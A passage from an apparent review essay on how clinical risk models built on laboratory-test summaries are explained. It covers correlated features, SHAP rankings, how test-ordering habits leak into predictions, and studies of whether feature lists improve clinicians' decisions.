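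Even within logistic regression, the choice of penalty strength can be nearly arbitrary. Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when they varied it over several orders of magnitude. To spread the weight over correlated features, they based the explanation on a model with the strongest penalty whose error was within one standard error of the best. That model's AUC was 0.749, compared with 0.751 for the model they used for prediction. This is a sensible way to get a steadier list, but the list then describes a different model from the one that makes the predictions. The hospital would do better to use the explained model for prediction too.

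### One model, several rankings

Rankings can also differ when the data and the model stay the same. For example, a linear model might have weights of 0.5 for the latest creatinine, 0.4 for the maximum creatinine and 0.3 for age. All three features are standardised, the two creatinine features have a correlation of 0.95, and age is unrelated to both.

| Method | Latest | Maximum | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
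| SHAP with marginal filling (standard deviation of contributions) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| SHAP with conditional filling (standard deviation of contributions) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy lost after retraining without the feature, $w^2(1-R^2)$ | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

Both SHAP methods rank age last. Retraining ranks it first because nothing else in the model can replace it, while each creatinine feature has a near-copy. Conditional filling makes the creatinine features almost equal, so a small change in the data could reverse their order. None of these numbers is a mistake, and more patients would not bring the methods into agreement, so the modeller has to choose the method that fits the question before looking at the results.

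Syed and colleagues made a related comparison on their diabetes model, checking whether each patient's largest SHAP value pointed towards the predicted class. In one dataset, it pointed the other way for 7.3% of patients, and 18.4% of those predictions were wrong, compared with 3.1% of the rest. The figures for the other dataset cannot all be right, because they imply that the model was wrong for 12% of patients, while its reported accuracy implies 24%. Several smaller contributions can outweigh the largest one, so a largest value that points away from the predicted class does not mean that the prediction or the SHAP values were miscalculated. It may still be a useful sign that the prediction is a close call.

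### Three diabetes lists that agree

The 2016 supplement has lists for three diabetes codes. They agree with each other closely.

| Diagnosis | First | Second | Third | Highest glucose feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Alanine aminotransferase, minimum (−0.683) | Creatinine, decreasing (0.644) | Glucose, decreasing (−0.235) | Decreasing, 3rd |
| Type 2, uncontrolled | Alanine aminotransferase, minimum (−0.727) | Creatinine, decreasing (0.607) | Total cholesterol, latest (0.388) | Maximum, 7th |
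| Type 2, not stated as uncontrolled | Alanine aminotransferase, minimum (−0.406) | Aspartate aminotransferase, increasing (−0.371) | Creatinine, decreasing (0.284) | Maximum, 6th |

Diabetes is a disease of high blood glucose, and glucose was one of the 18 tests, but the latest glucose value is not among the top 20 features for any of the three codes. A liver enzyme ranks first for all three. Because the models share a study population, features and software, any fault in these would affect all three models, so their agreement is not three independent confirmations. Razavian and colleagues do not discuss this pattern, so the following explanations are inferences.

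The first is correlation, which may have led the models to put weight on the maximum glucose at the expense of the latest value. But correlation cannot fully explain the list for uncontrolled type 2 diabetes. The smallest weight on that list is 0.136, so even if the unlisted latest and minimum glucose both had weights of that size, raising all of a patient's glucose results by one standard deviation would add at most 0.47 to the log-odds. Raising all the alanine aminotransferase results by the same amount would subtract at least 0.73. Part of that large negative weight might offset the weight on aspartate aminotransferase, a related liver enzyme.

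The leading features may also partly reflect how often doctors tested the patient, because minimums and trend indicators both depend on the number of tests. If the researchers excluded existing cases separately for each code, someone with known type 2 diabetes and frequent blood tests could still count as a new case of uncontrolled diabetes.

A third possibility is that the column names were misaligned with the weights. The paper's table of tests has glucose directly above alanine aminotransferase, and a shift by one row would attach the weights for glucose to the liver enzyme. A shift alone would not fully explain the list, because a low minimum glucose would then raise the predicted risk of diabetes, so the names of the summaries would have to be wrong as well. The paper does not give the order of the columns in the model, so we cannot tell from the lists alone whether this happened.

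A bootstrap would not show whether the features are misnamed or reflect testing habits, because either problem would recur in every sample from the same insurer. The minimum of alanine aminotransferase could get a rank interval of 1 to 1 despite these problems. It would be more useful to change only a test patient's glucose results and see which columns change, compare the average minimum between people with and without diabetes, and refit the model with the number of tests as a feature.

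### Grouping the features by test

The simplest remedy for correlated summaries is to give each test one entry by adding up its features' contributions for each patient, as with the two chloride features earlier. The test's importance in the whole model is then the average absolute value of these sums across patients, or their standard deviation. In the penalty example, creatinine as a whole has a standard deviation of 0.30 without a penalty, 0.20 with L1 and 0.24 with L2. These values are the same in both samples, although the individual features swapped places.

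The weights have to be added before taking the absolute value. In the model that subtracts the minimum creatinine from the latest value, the weights are +1 and −1. They sum to 0, which is correct because the patient's general creatinine level cancels out and only the rise counts. Adding their absolute values gives 2, which wrongly suggests that the model responds strongly to the general level.

Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues grouped their 20 features into five domains in this way. Age and sex together scored 0.317, body measurements 0.272, products of two features 0.195, blood tests 0.152 and blood pressure 0.105. Body mass index ranked 12th on its own, but body measurements as a group ranked second. Some ambiguity remained, because they put the product of body mass index and age in the group of products, although it overlaps with both body measurements and age.

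Tests can be correlated with each other too. If the 2016 models' inputs were grouped by test, weight could still shift among urea nitrogen, creatinine and their ratio. Grouping by organ would solve that, but a doctor would learn much less from an entry called "kidney tests".

The main drawback of grouping is that it hides how results changed over time. Patients A and B from the first section would both have an entry for creatinine, with nothing to show that Patient A's had risen. An entry for a whole test may also have no single direction, if a high level raises the predicted risk and a recent rise lowers it.

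One compromise is to describe each test by a level and a change from that level, as the infant-growth study did. In the example with a personal baseline and a change caused by disease, the latest value and the minimum have a correlation of 0.83, which makes the variance of each weight 3.3 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. The minimum and the rise from it are uncorrelated in that example, so the variance is not inflated, and the list still shows which patients are getting worse. In real data, the minimum and the rise will usually be somewhat correlated, but often less than two overlapping levels are.

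Some researchers drop features that are highly correlated with others. *Psychological factors demonstrate the largest incremental predictive value*, a study of second injuries after knee-ligament surgery, kept only the easier feature to interpret from each pair in the same clinical domain with a correlation above 0.70. This makes the weights steadier, but which of the two can appear on the list is then the researchers' choice rather than a finding. The study names the pairs in its supplement, as any paper that drops features this way should, because a dropped feature may predict the outcome just as well as the one that was kept.

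## Checking what the list has picked up from the ordering of tests

A patient has a creatinine result only if somebody ordered the test, and doctors order more tests when they are worried. Whether, when and how often a patient is tested therefore gives information about the patient, which is known as informative ordering. Summary features reflect some of this information, so part of the weight on "creatinine, maximum" may come from doctors' concern. As with the diabetes lists, a bootstrap cannot detect this. Comparing sick and healthy patients cannot detect it either, because the recorded maximum is higher in the sick.

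### How well an order predicts without its result

In *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018), Agniel, Kohane and Weber studied 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the hospitals' records listed a patient as alive three years later. The predictors were age, sex, race and whether the patient had had the test. Having had the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the tests, even though the models did not include any test results.

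For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and for the other 22 they were more likely to survive. The 22 include cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

The researchers then compared timing with results. For each patient and test, they picked one result at random, along with the previous result of the same test. One model used the two values and whether the laboratory had flagged them as abnormal. Another used the hour and weekday of the orders and the time between them. They could do this for 210 tests. For 174 of these, at least one model predicted better than age, sex and race did, and for 118 of the 174, the timing model predicted better than the model using values. The interval between tests was the best single predictor for 76 tests, and the result was for 56.

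The white blood cell count, which rises in many infections, shows how large the effect can be.

| Patients with a normal count | Three-year survival | Patients with an abnormal count | Three-year survival (low count; high count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at 4 am | 85.4% | Test at 4 pm | 93.0%; 91.4% |
| Test on a Sunday | 87.8% | Test on a Wednesday | 87.4%; 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | At least a year after the last test | 97.4%; 95.3% |

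Doctors rarely order a white cell count at 4 am, or repeat one within a day, unless the patient is ill. Early-morning tests mostly come from patients already in hospital, but being in hospital explained only part of the effect of the time of day.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, with a single test in each, so the timing could stand in for everything else about the patient. In a model with 18 tests, the other results would supply some of that information, and timing would probably add less. Models built on summary features also usually leave out the hour of the day, but the number of tests and the gaps between them are harder to exclude.

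The effects of test ordering can also be mistaken for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a 24-hour rhythm in the glucose levels of intensive-care patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

Measuring how much more often doctors test sicker people requires a measure of health that does not come from the test records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) used the grade that anaesthetists give patients before a procedure, which is based partly on examining them. Among 10,000 patients, those in class 1 (healthy) had laboratory results on an average of 2.9 days in the previous year, compared with 9.4 days for those in class 4, whose illness constantly threatened their lives. After adjusting for age, sex, diagnosis,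 procedure and type of admission, the ratio of class 4 to class 1 was 5.05.

*Testing bias in clinical databases* points out that doctors also request fewer tests for patients who will probably turn out normal, to spare them the burden and save money. Earlier results influence the next order too. In a 2010 paper that appeared online in 2026, Valko and Hauskrecht predicted doctors' decisions about 335 laboratory tests and 407 medications in 4,486 patients after heart surgery. A small set of features was often enough to predict a decision. The time since the last test and the latest values predicted orders well, while trends were less useful.

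### Extremes grow with the number of tests

The more tests a stable patient has, the higher their highest result tends to be. If the results are normally distributed, the expected maximum is 0.56 standard deviations above the patient's average with two tests and 1.54 with ten.

In the renal list, maximum creatinine has a weight of 0.4837 per standard deviation of all patients' results. Suppose that a stable patient's own results vary by 0.3 of that unit. Ten tests instead of two then add

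$$0.4837 \times 0.3 \times (1.54 - 0.56) = 0.14$$

to the log-odds, which raises the odds by 15%. For creatinine, 0.3 is on the high side. With the within-person variation of about 5% from earlier and a standard deviation of 0.4 mg/dL across patients, the figure would be 0.13 and the effect 0.06. Tests that fluctuate more within each person, relative to the differences between people, have larger effects.

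With more tests, the minimum falls by as much as the maximum rises, so their weights have to be read together. In the list that Razavian and colleagues give for anaemia in chronic kidney disease, maximum creatinine has a weight of 0.56 and minimum creatinine a weight of 0.47. With variation of 0.3, having ten tests instead of two has nearly opposite effects through the maximum and the minimum, leaving a net effect of 0.03.

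If the weights on the maximum and minimum have opposite signs, their effects add up. Suppose creatinine is unrelated to a disease, but doctors test people who will develop the disease ten times and everyone else twice. With the same variation of 0.3, the maximum alone gives an AUC of 0.58. The difference between the maximum and minimum gives about 0.94, because it removes each patient's general level and depends mostly on the number of tests. The list would then have two creatinine features at the top, and both would reflect only how often doctors ordered the test.

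"Latest minus minimum", which isolated the change due to disease in the suppressor example, has the same weakness. In a stable patient, the expected gap between the latest result and the minimum grows from 0.56 to 1.54 times the patient's own standard deviation as the number of tests rises from two to ten.

*Sampling rate causes bias in APACHE II and SAPS II scores*, by Suistomaa, Kari and Ruokonen, shows the effect in an intensive-care experiment. APACHE II and SAPS II are severity scores based on the worst values from a patient's first 24 hours. The researchers calculated both scores for 69 emergency patients in two ways. The first used hourly nursing records and the blood tests that doctors had ordered. The second used blood pressure and similar measurements taken every two minutes, and blood tests taken every two hours.

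With the more frequent data, both scores were about 14% higher for the same patients on the same day. The average risk of death predicted by SAPS II rose from 0.23 to 0.31. More frequent monitoring of circulation and temperature accounted for much of the increase, but the extra blood tests also contributed. Measuring more often also made the hospital look better, because expected deaths rose while actual deaths stayed at eight.

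Means and least-squares slopes do not have this problem. Extra tests make them more precise and, in a stable patient, do not bias them upward or downward.

### Trend indicators and filled-in values

The two trend indicators of a test together also record whether the patient had a second result. To separate that information from the direction of the change, let "increasing" have weight $a$ and "decreasing" have weight $b$. Then

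$$a\cdot\text{inc} + b\cdot\text{dec} = \frac{a+b}{2}\,(\text{inc}+\text{dec}) + \frac{a-b}{2}\,(\text{inc}-\text{dec}).$$

If the rule compares the last result with the first, the weight on the sum inc + dec mostly reflects whether the patient had a repeat test, and the weight on the difference inc − dec reflects whether the result rose or fell. Here is the calculation for four pairs from the 2016 supplement.

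| Disease and test | Increasing | Decreasing | Weight on a repeat test | Weight on direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia in chronic kidney disease: triglyceride | −0.300 | −0.301 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Unspecified kidney and ureter disorders: LDL cholesterol | −0.150 | −0.133 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Type 1 diabetes: urea nitrogen | −0.172 | 0.220 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| Type 1 diabetes: protein | 0.153 | −0.072 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

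Rising and falling results for triglyceride, a type of fat in the blood, lower the predicted risk by the same amount. Repeating the test seems to be what matters, and it multiplies the odds by 0.74. This fits the Boston finding that cholesterol tests are associated with better survival. Doctors often order blood fat tests separately from the metabolic panel, so more patients would have only one blood fat result than only one result for urea nitrogen or protein. In the two diabetes pairs, most of the weight depends on whether results rise or fall.

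This interpretation depends on a rule that Razavian and colleagues did not publish. If "increasing" instead requires every result to be higher than the one before, two different results always satisfy either this rule or its opposite. Three different results in random order do so a third of the time, and four do so only one time in twelve. The sum would then mainly identify patients with few tests, and the weight of −0.30 would lower the scores of people whom doctors had rarely tested.

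Repeating a test after a worrying result can also create a trend from chance variation. If doctors repeat a test only when the result is at least 1.5 of the patient's own standard deviations above the usual level, the second result is lower than the first 97% of the time in a stable patient. The indicator for a decrease is then a sign that a doctor was concerned. In the 2016 lists, falling creatinine raises the predicted risk of end-stage renal disease (weight 0.192), acute kidney failure (0.275) and heart failure (0.213). This is unexpected, because creatinine accumulates when the kidneys fail. Repeat tests may be part of the explanation, although these weights also depend on the other creatinine features.

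Missing tests cause a different problem, because many modellers fill the gap with the average, which is 0 after standardisation. Suppose that 2% of patients without an albumin test develop a disease, compared with 10% of those with an average albumin result. Both groups have a 0 in the albumin column, so a model with only that feature has to give them the same risk, although their log-odds differ by 1.7. The contribution $w(x-\mu)$ is also zero for both groups. A local list would therefore show that albumin had no effect on the prediction, even though patients without the test had a lower risk.

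When missing results are filled in with the average, a tree model can use the filled-in value to identify patients who weren't tested. If the average albumin is 4.137 g/dL and the laboratory reports one decimal place, only untested patients have exactly 4.137. Two splits are enough to separate them, and a SHAP ranking then lists this information under "albumin", although it came from the absence of a test order. A separate yes-or-no feature for "albumin measured" at least puts the information under the right name.

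### Four checks

The simplest check is to fit a model to the number of tests, without their results, and compare its AUC with the full model's. For the 2016 models, this would take 18 counts per patient. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the counts carry little information. A high AUC would mean that the full model could be relying heavily on ordering, but would not show that it does.

Lübberstedt and colleagues ran this check in their study of cancer patients. A model given only test counts and the length of the window had a mean AUC of 0.649 across diagnoses, compared with 0.734 for the full transformer. When they shuffled which test went into which input, keeping the overall amount of testing the same, the AUC fell to 0.57. They conclude that the predictions depend on the tests' identities and values rather than on how often doctors ordered them.

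They also argue that fixed panels limit the problem. A sodium result usually comes from a routine order for a metabolic panel, so it doesn't imply that anyone suspected a sodium disorder. Because a separate model fills in every missing value, the transformer receives the number and spacing of the test days but not which tests the doctor ordered.

The panel argument is convincing for individual tests like sodium, and it also applies to most of the 18 tests in the 2016 study, but it does not cover the decision to take blood in the first place. An AUC of 0.649 is also well above chance (0.5), about 64% of the way to 0.734. Some of that improvement over chance probably comes from age and sex, which the researchers included in the baselines that used only one kind of summary.

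The shuffling result is weaker evidence than it looks because putting haemoglobin values into the creatinine input creates records that no real patient could have. A network may predict poorly from such records even if it normally relies heavily on the test dates. The result does show that the amount of testing alone is not enough to maintain the transformer's accuracy. One could measure how much the dates contribute by deleting test days at random until all patients had the same number, then retraining.

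A second check is to add the test counts to the model as features and refit it. Logarithms of the counts usually work better, because the counts vary widely between patients. If the weight of maximum creatinine drops from 0.48 to 0.20 when the number of creatinine tests is added, the maximum was probably acting as a proxy for that number. The drop can overstate this, because sicker patients have both higher creatinine and more tests, so the count may take some of the weight due to creatinine itself.

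Keeping the test counts in the final model makes its use of test ordering visible in the list, but it also creates a feedback loop. If doctors respond to a high score by ordering more tests, the extra tests can raise the score again.

The most direct check is to compare patients whom doctors tested equally often. With enough data, one can compute the AUC and refit the weights separately for patients with three tests, four tests and so on. Otherwise, one can draw three results at random from every patient who has at least three, compute the features from those, refit the model and repeat this many times. This stops the maximum from growing with the number of tests. However, the timing of the drawn results may still differ between patients, and the check leaves out patients with fewer than three results.

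A fourth check looks for the effect of tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected the diagnosis. Lübberstedt and colleagues left no gap between the observation window and the outcome period, so they recomputed the AUCs without the events recorded in the first 90 days. The AUC for death hardly changed (0.697 and 0.696). Among the eight groups of diagnoses, bacterial infections had the largest drop, 0.062, and the AUC for type 2 diabetes fell to 0.589. Tests ordered on suspicion may have contributed to the original AUCs, but the check also removes some patients whose infection came back later, so those tests may not explain the whole drop.

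### When another hospital orders differently

Ordering habits vary with the type of care. According to *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, first-line care tends to produce many normal results from a limited set of tests, while specialists at academic hospitals order a wider range and find more abnormal results. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model like theirs might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied the data.

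If the renal model moves from a hospital that tests everyone twice to one that tests everyone ten times, its predicted risks are too high. With within-patient variation of 0.3, the extra tests add an average of 0.14 to the log-odds of stable patients through maximum creatinine alone. The AUC may barely change, because everyone's predicted risk goes up together. If only the diabetes clinic tests more often, its patients also move up the ranking.

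The global list is the same at both hospitals because the weights have not changed, so readers cannot detect the problem from it. In the local lists, maximum creatinine contributes more even though the patients are no sicker. If the second hospital refits the model, the global list may change as well. Where every patient has the same number of tests, the count carries no information, and maximum creatinine loses any weight it had gained by reflecting that count.

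Evidence from intensive care is mixed on how well such information transfers. Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, trained neural networks on hourly records with and without a yes-or-no feature for whether each measurement was present. For the two sepsis tasks, they trained the networks on data from one US hospital system and tested them on data from another.

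| Task | AUC without the features | AUC with them |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| Length of stay, above or below three days | 0.737 | 0.814 |
| Sepsis at any time, from the whole stay | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Sepsis, predicted every hour | 0.766 | 0.757 |

The whole-stay sepsis result suggests that information about ordering can transfer between hospitals. However, the record of a whole stay includes tests that doctors ordered after they suspected or diagnosed sepsis, so some of the gain may come from their response to the disease. In the hourly task, which is closer to how a hospital would use such a model, the features led to earlier detection but more false alarms. The AUC was also slightly lower, although the confidence intervals overlap.

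Singh and colleagues also describe a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which the organisers tested the entries at a third hospital whose data the teams had never seen. Scores dropped substantially there, and more for models with elaborate features for missing data than for models with simple ones or none. The entries also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

A hospital considering a model can compare its own number of tests per patient with the number in the original data, if the developers published it. They could do so by adding a column to the top-weight list that gives, for each test, the median number of results per patient and the share of patients who had none.

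## Showing the list to clinicians: trust, reliance and better decisions

A list that passes every statistical check may still not help patients, because any benefit depends on what clinicians do after reading it. Studies of how clinicians respond use three outcomes. Trust is what clinicians say about a model, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is whether they follow its advice. Decision quality is whether they make the right choice, including when the model is wrong. Researchers often measure only trust or reliance but present the results as evidence about decision quality.

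### How acceptance can rise while decisions get worse

Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, describe appropriate reliance as following a model when it is correct and overriding it when it is not. For a yes-or-no decision, this is easy to put into numbers. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the model is right, $f_r$ the share of right advice that doctors follow and $f_w$ the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

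$$\text{advice accepted} = a f_r + (1-a) f_w, \qquad \text{right decisions} = a f_r + (1-a)(1-f_w).$$

Here is an invented example with a model that is right 80% of the time.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a list | 90% | 40% | 80% | 84% |
| With a list | 93% | 70% | 88% | 80% |

The list makes doctors accept more advice and decide worse. A study that recorded only acceptance would count it as a success.

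A list improves decisions only if the increase in $f_r$, times $a$, is larger than the increase in $f_w$, times $1-a$. For this model, doctors have to gain at least one point on right advice for every four they lose on wrong advice. For an alert that is right only 20% of the time, it is the other way round, and they have to gain four points for every one they lose. (This counts all errors equally. Missing a case of sepsis usually costs more than an unnecessary check.)

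Stated trust is a poor substitute for measuring reliance or better decisions. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust explained at most 24% of the variance in reliance. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for patients on a screen, sometimes with an AI suggestion and sometimes with a suggestion plus a simple display of feature importance. The suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding feature importance did not increase that influence. The usefulness doctors reported was also unrelated to whether the explanation had changed their prescriptions.

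High reliance can also be mistaken for success. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* showed ten clinicians three kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, for a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients need a hospital bed. A thesis from the same project, by Orlowska, reports that clinicians complied with 86% of the predictions, although only 50% were correct. They must therefore have followed at least 72% of the wrong predictions. The study compared the explanations only with each other, so compliance might have been just as high without any explanation.

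### What clinicians found hard to read

Doctors read laboratory results every day, but they rarely see a standard deviation or a least-squares slope. In *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with six clinicians at a Chinese children's hospital on a model that predicts complications after surgery. The model's inputs included the standard deviation and linear trend of a vital sign during the operation. A doctor who knows what a fast pulse means may not know whether a trend of 0.3 is high or what it implies.

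All six clinicians found it hard to explore hundreds of features and wanted related ones grouped together, such as the mean, standard deviation and trend of the pulse. They also wanted reference values. Laboratories print a normal range beside a creatinine result, but nobody publishes one for the slope of creatinine, so VBridge calculates ranges from a group of comparable patients. These ranges help, but they describe what is common in the group, which may not be healthy. For example, a steep rise in creatinine can be common among patients with advanced kidney disease.

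The clinicians' other main request was to be able to trace a feature back to the original record. One of them estimated that finding the measurements behind a feature by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes. VBridge keeps track of how it computed each feature, so a doctor can select a feature and see the measurements used to compute it. Three of the six clinicians also wanted the display to mark the risky stretch of a long series. One of the three was more interested in a run of values than in a single odd value, which might be an error.

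Barda and colleagues (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, reached a similar design. Their final display explains predictions using groups of features, and a reader can open a group to see its members. Plots of the raw results highlight the points used to compute each feature. The display also describes trends in words, as in "Cr has increased since minimum value", where Cr is creatinine.

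That wording is much easier to read than a weight on "latest minus nadir", but it is true of every patient whose latest result is not their lowest. In a stable patient with six different results, it is true five times out of six. A better line would give the size and dates of the change. For Patient C, it could read "Creatinine 1.20 mg/dL, up 26% from its lowest result (0.95, taken 25 months earlier)", with a note on how large a change must be before it probably exceeds ordinary variation.

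Later studies found some of the same problems. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular staff, several of whom did not at first understand the axis labels or units of a SHAP chart. They liked the bars and colours once somebody had explained them, but asked for normal ranges and a better view of change over time. One participant in Barbu and colleagues' study pointed out that Estonian doctors record cholesterol in millimoles per litre, while the tool displayed milligrams per decilitre.

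That study also shows that people can easily confuse a global list with a local one. Five people with healthcare training used a standard dashboard for a heart-disease model and were asked which feature had contributed most to the prediction for one patient. All five named the top feature of the global ranking. Two said they were unsure which ranking the question meant. One also seems to have been unsure whether "average of population", the chart's starting value, counted as a contributing feature. When they asked a chatbot that used the same model and explanation methods the same kind of question, four of the five named the right feature for their patient.

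Five people are too few to estimate how common the mistake is, and the researchers had excluded another five whose submissions failed their quality checks. But the remedy is easy. A screen for one patient should show only the contributions to that patient's prediction, and the global list should stay in the documentation.

A similar problem arose with the chatbot. When asked what model made the predictions, one participant named the language model that ran the conversation, although the predictions came from a decision tree.

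Designers also have to decide which inputs to show. Hardt and colleagues left medications out of their explanations because a drug such as norepinephrine is associated with a high risk of death even though it lowers that risk. Laboratory results and vital signs can mislead in the same way. In the study's data, a breath volume of 500 ml was associated with high risk although it is a normal value. This is partly because hospitals record breath volume only for patients on a ventilator, and doctors tend to set a fixed volume for the more serious cases.

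Leaving out such inputs avoids some bad inferences, but the contributions shown no longer add up to the prediction. One solution is to show their total contribution on a single line labelled "other inputs". A doctor can then see, for example, that treatments account for most of the predicted risk, without assuming that the drugs cause it.

Better displays still leave a gap between what clinicians want to know and what a weight list contains. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to act on an output within their usual work, while the AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics, which include weight lists, and performance figures.

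### Experiments on reliance and decision quality

Clinicians tend to prefer explanations written for them. Barbu and colleagues describe a controlled study in which 63 surgeons and physicians decided on blood products before operations. Clinician-friendly explanations got higher scores for acceptance, trust and usability than raw SHAP charts. These scores don't measure whether patients would have received the right amount of blood.

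Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, did measure accuracy. Their system, AICare, closely resembles the displays discussed so far. It plots a patient's predicted risk over successive visits and lists the most influential features, each of which can be opened to show its trend. A language model adds a written recommendation. During development, clinicians rejected fixed risk scores because these did not show how the disease had progressed.

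Sixteen clinicians, working with and without the AICare system, assessed either patients with end-stage renal disease or pregnant women at risk of preterm birth. They reported less mental effort (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.018) when using AICare, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians questioned the data more actively and took slightly longer. Junior clinicians interacted with the system less and used it mainly to structure their analysis.

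With sixteen people, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence, if real, is still a concern because more confident doctors may be less inclined to order another test or ask a colleague. The clinicians also saw all of AICare's parts together, so the feature list alone may not explain the results. The hospitals use AICare in daily work, but the experiment measured performance on set tasks and did not track patient outcomes.

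In an earlier intensive care study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians were asked to treat sepsis patients with and without AI recommendations. They often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, which an accept-or-reject measure would miss. The AI and its explanations also made cases seem harder. One clinician was surprised that a recommendation could depend on "something like a BUN [blood urea nitrogen] change". A BUN change summarizes a laboratory history, as the entries of a top-weight list do. Seeing it might prompt a useful second look or just waste the doctor's time, and how hard the case seems does not show which happened.

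Some of the same researchers have since tested decision quality directly in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). They gave 228 US critical-care physicians four to six difficult cases each, taken from real patients. The doctors chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every option beforehand without seeing the AI's output. Each doctor saw one of three kinds of advice, assigned at random, and no advice for one case.

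| Advice | Doctors' choices that were optimal | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The advice was poor, and doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They also did better than doctors without advice, but not statistically significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). Their difference from the "options to avoid" group was significant (p = 0.002).

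The doctors chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they had no advice. This shift was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, so they did not simply recognise bad recommendations and ignore them. Many moved to a plan one step away from the recommended one, which seems to have helped. When the advice was poor, these neighbouring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

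That last comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one because it groups doctors by what they chose, and its result depends on where the good treatments happened to lie in six cases. Adjusting poor advice works well if the advice is usually close to a good treatment, but it would not work well if the advice pointed in the wrong direction.

The experiment varied the form of the advice and did not test feature lists, but its results suggest that extra information can make advice less helpful. Sivaraman and colleagues expected the less prescriptive formats to leave doctors more room to think, but these formats helped less, possibly because doctors spent their effort working out what the display meant. A list of twenty weights could have the same effect.

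Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% unaided. It fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and by 9.1 points when those predictions came with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance, so the heat maps did not reliably help clinicians notice the bias. This is only indirect evidence about laboratory models, because a weight list names measurements instead of marking regions of an image, and a strange measurement may be easier to spot.

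Experience partly protects clinicians from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises a skin-diagnosis experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

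In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) used an invented disease and drug to test whether doctors learn from their patients when a model is unreliable. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had labelled as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

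The physicians gave the drug more often to the "highly sensitive" patients, and at the end judged it more effective for them. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on any patient, and the physicians failed to notice that too. How reliable they considered the AI had no detectable effect on how they distributed the drug, so this is another case where stated trust did not match reliance.

An example shows why it was hard to notice that the labels were wrong. Suppose a doctor treats 80% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 50% of the others. Overall, 60% of the first group and 45% of the second then recover, so the labels appear to be right. The doctor would have to compare only the treated patients to see that the same share, 70%, recovers in each group.

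The physicians had no other information about the patients and no explanation of the labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about settings where doctors have a screen full of laboratory results. Still, its findings make it risky to assume that doctors will discover a model's faults by using it after a hospital installs it.

### The argument that explanations give false reassurance

Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case against using explanations for single patients. As *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* summarises it, common explanation methods may fail to make individual decisions transparent, support trust in them or reveal bias, and they should not replace rigorous validation. They argue in part that an explanation shows which inputs mattered but not whether the model was right to use them that way. Readers have to judge that for themselves,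 and they tend to interpret the explanation in a way that fits what they already believe.

A top-weight list can look plausible even when the prediction is wrong. A model for kidney failure, for example, will usually have creatinine near the top of a patient's list whether or not its prediction for that patient is right. One clinician in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* approved of a SHAP chart because its top entry, a blood marker of heart failure, "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". The match shows that the model uses a sensible marker, but not that it gave the marker the right weight for that patient.

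How much a sensible list should reassure a doctor depends on how often wrong predictions also come with one. Say that a model is right 80% of the time, and that a list looks sensible for 90% of right predictions and 85% of wrong ones. The odds that a prediction is right start at 4 to 1. After the doctor sees a sensible list, they are

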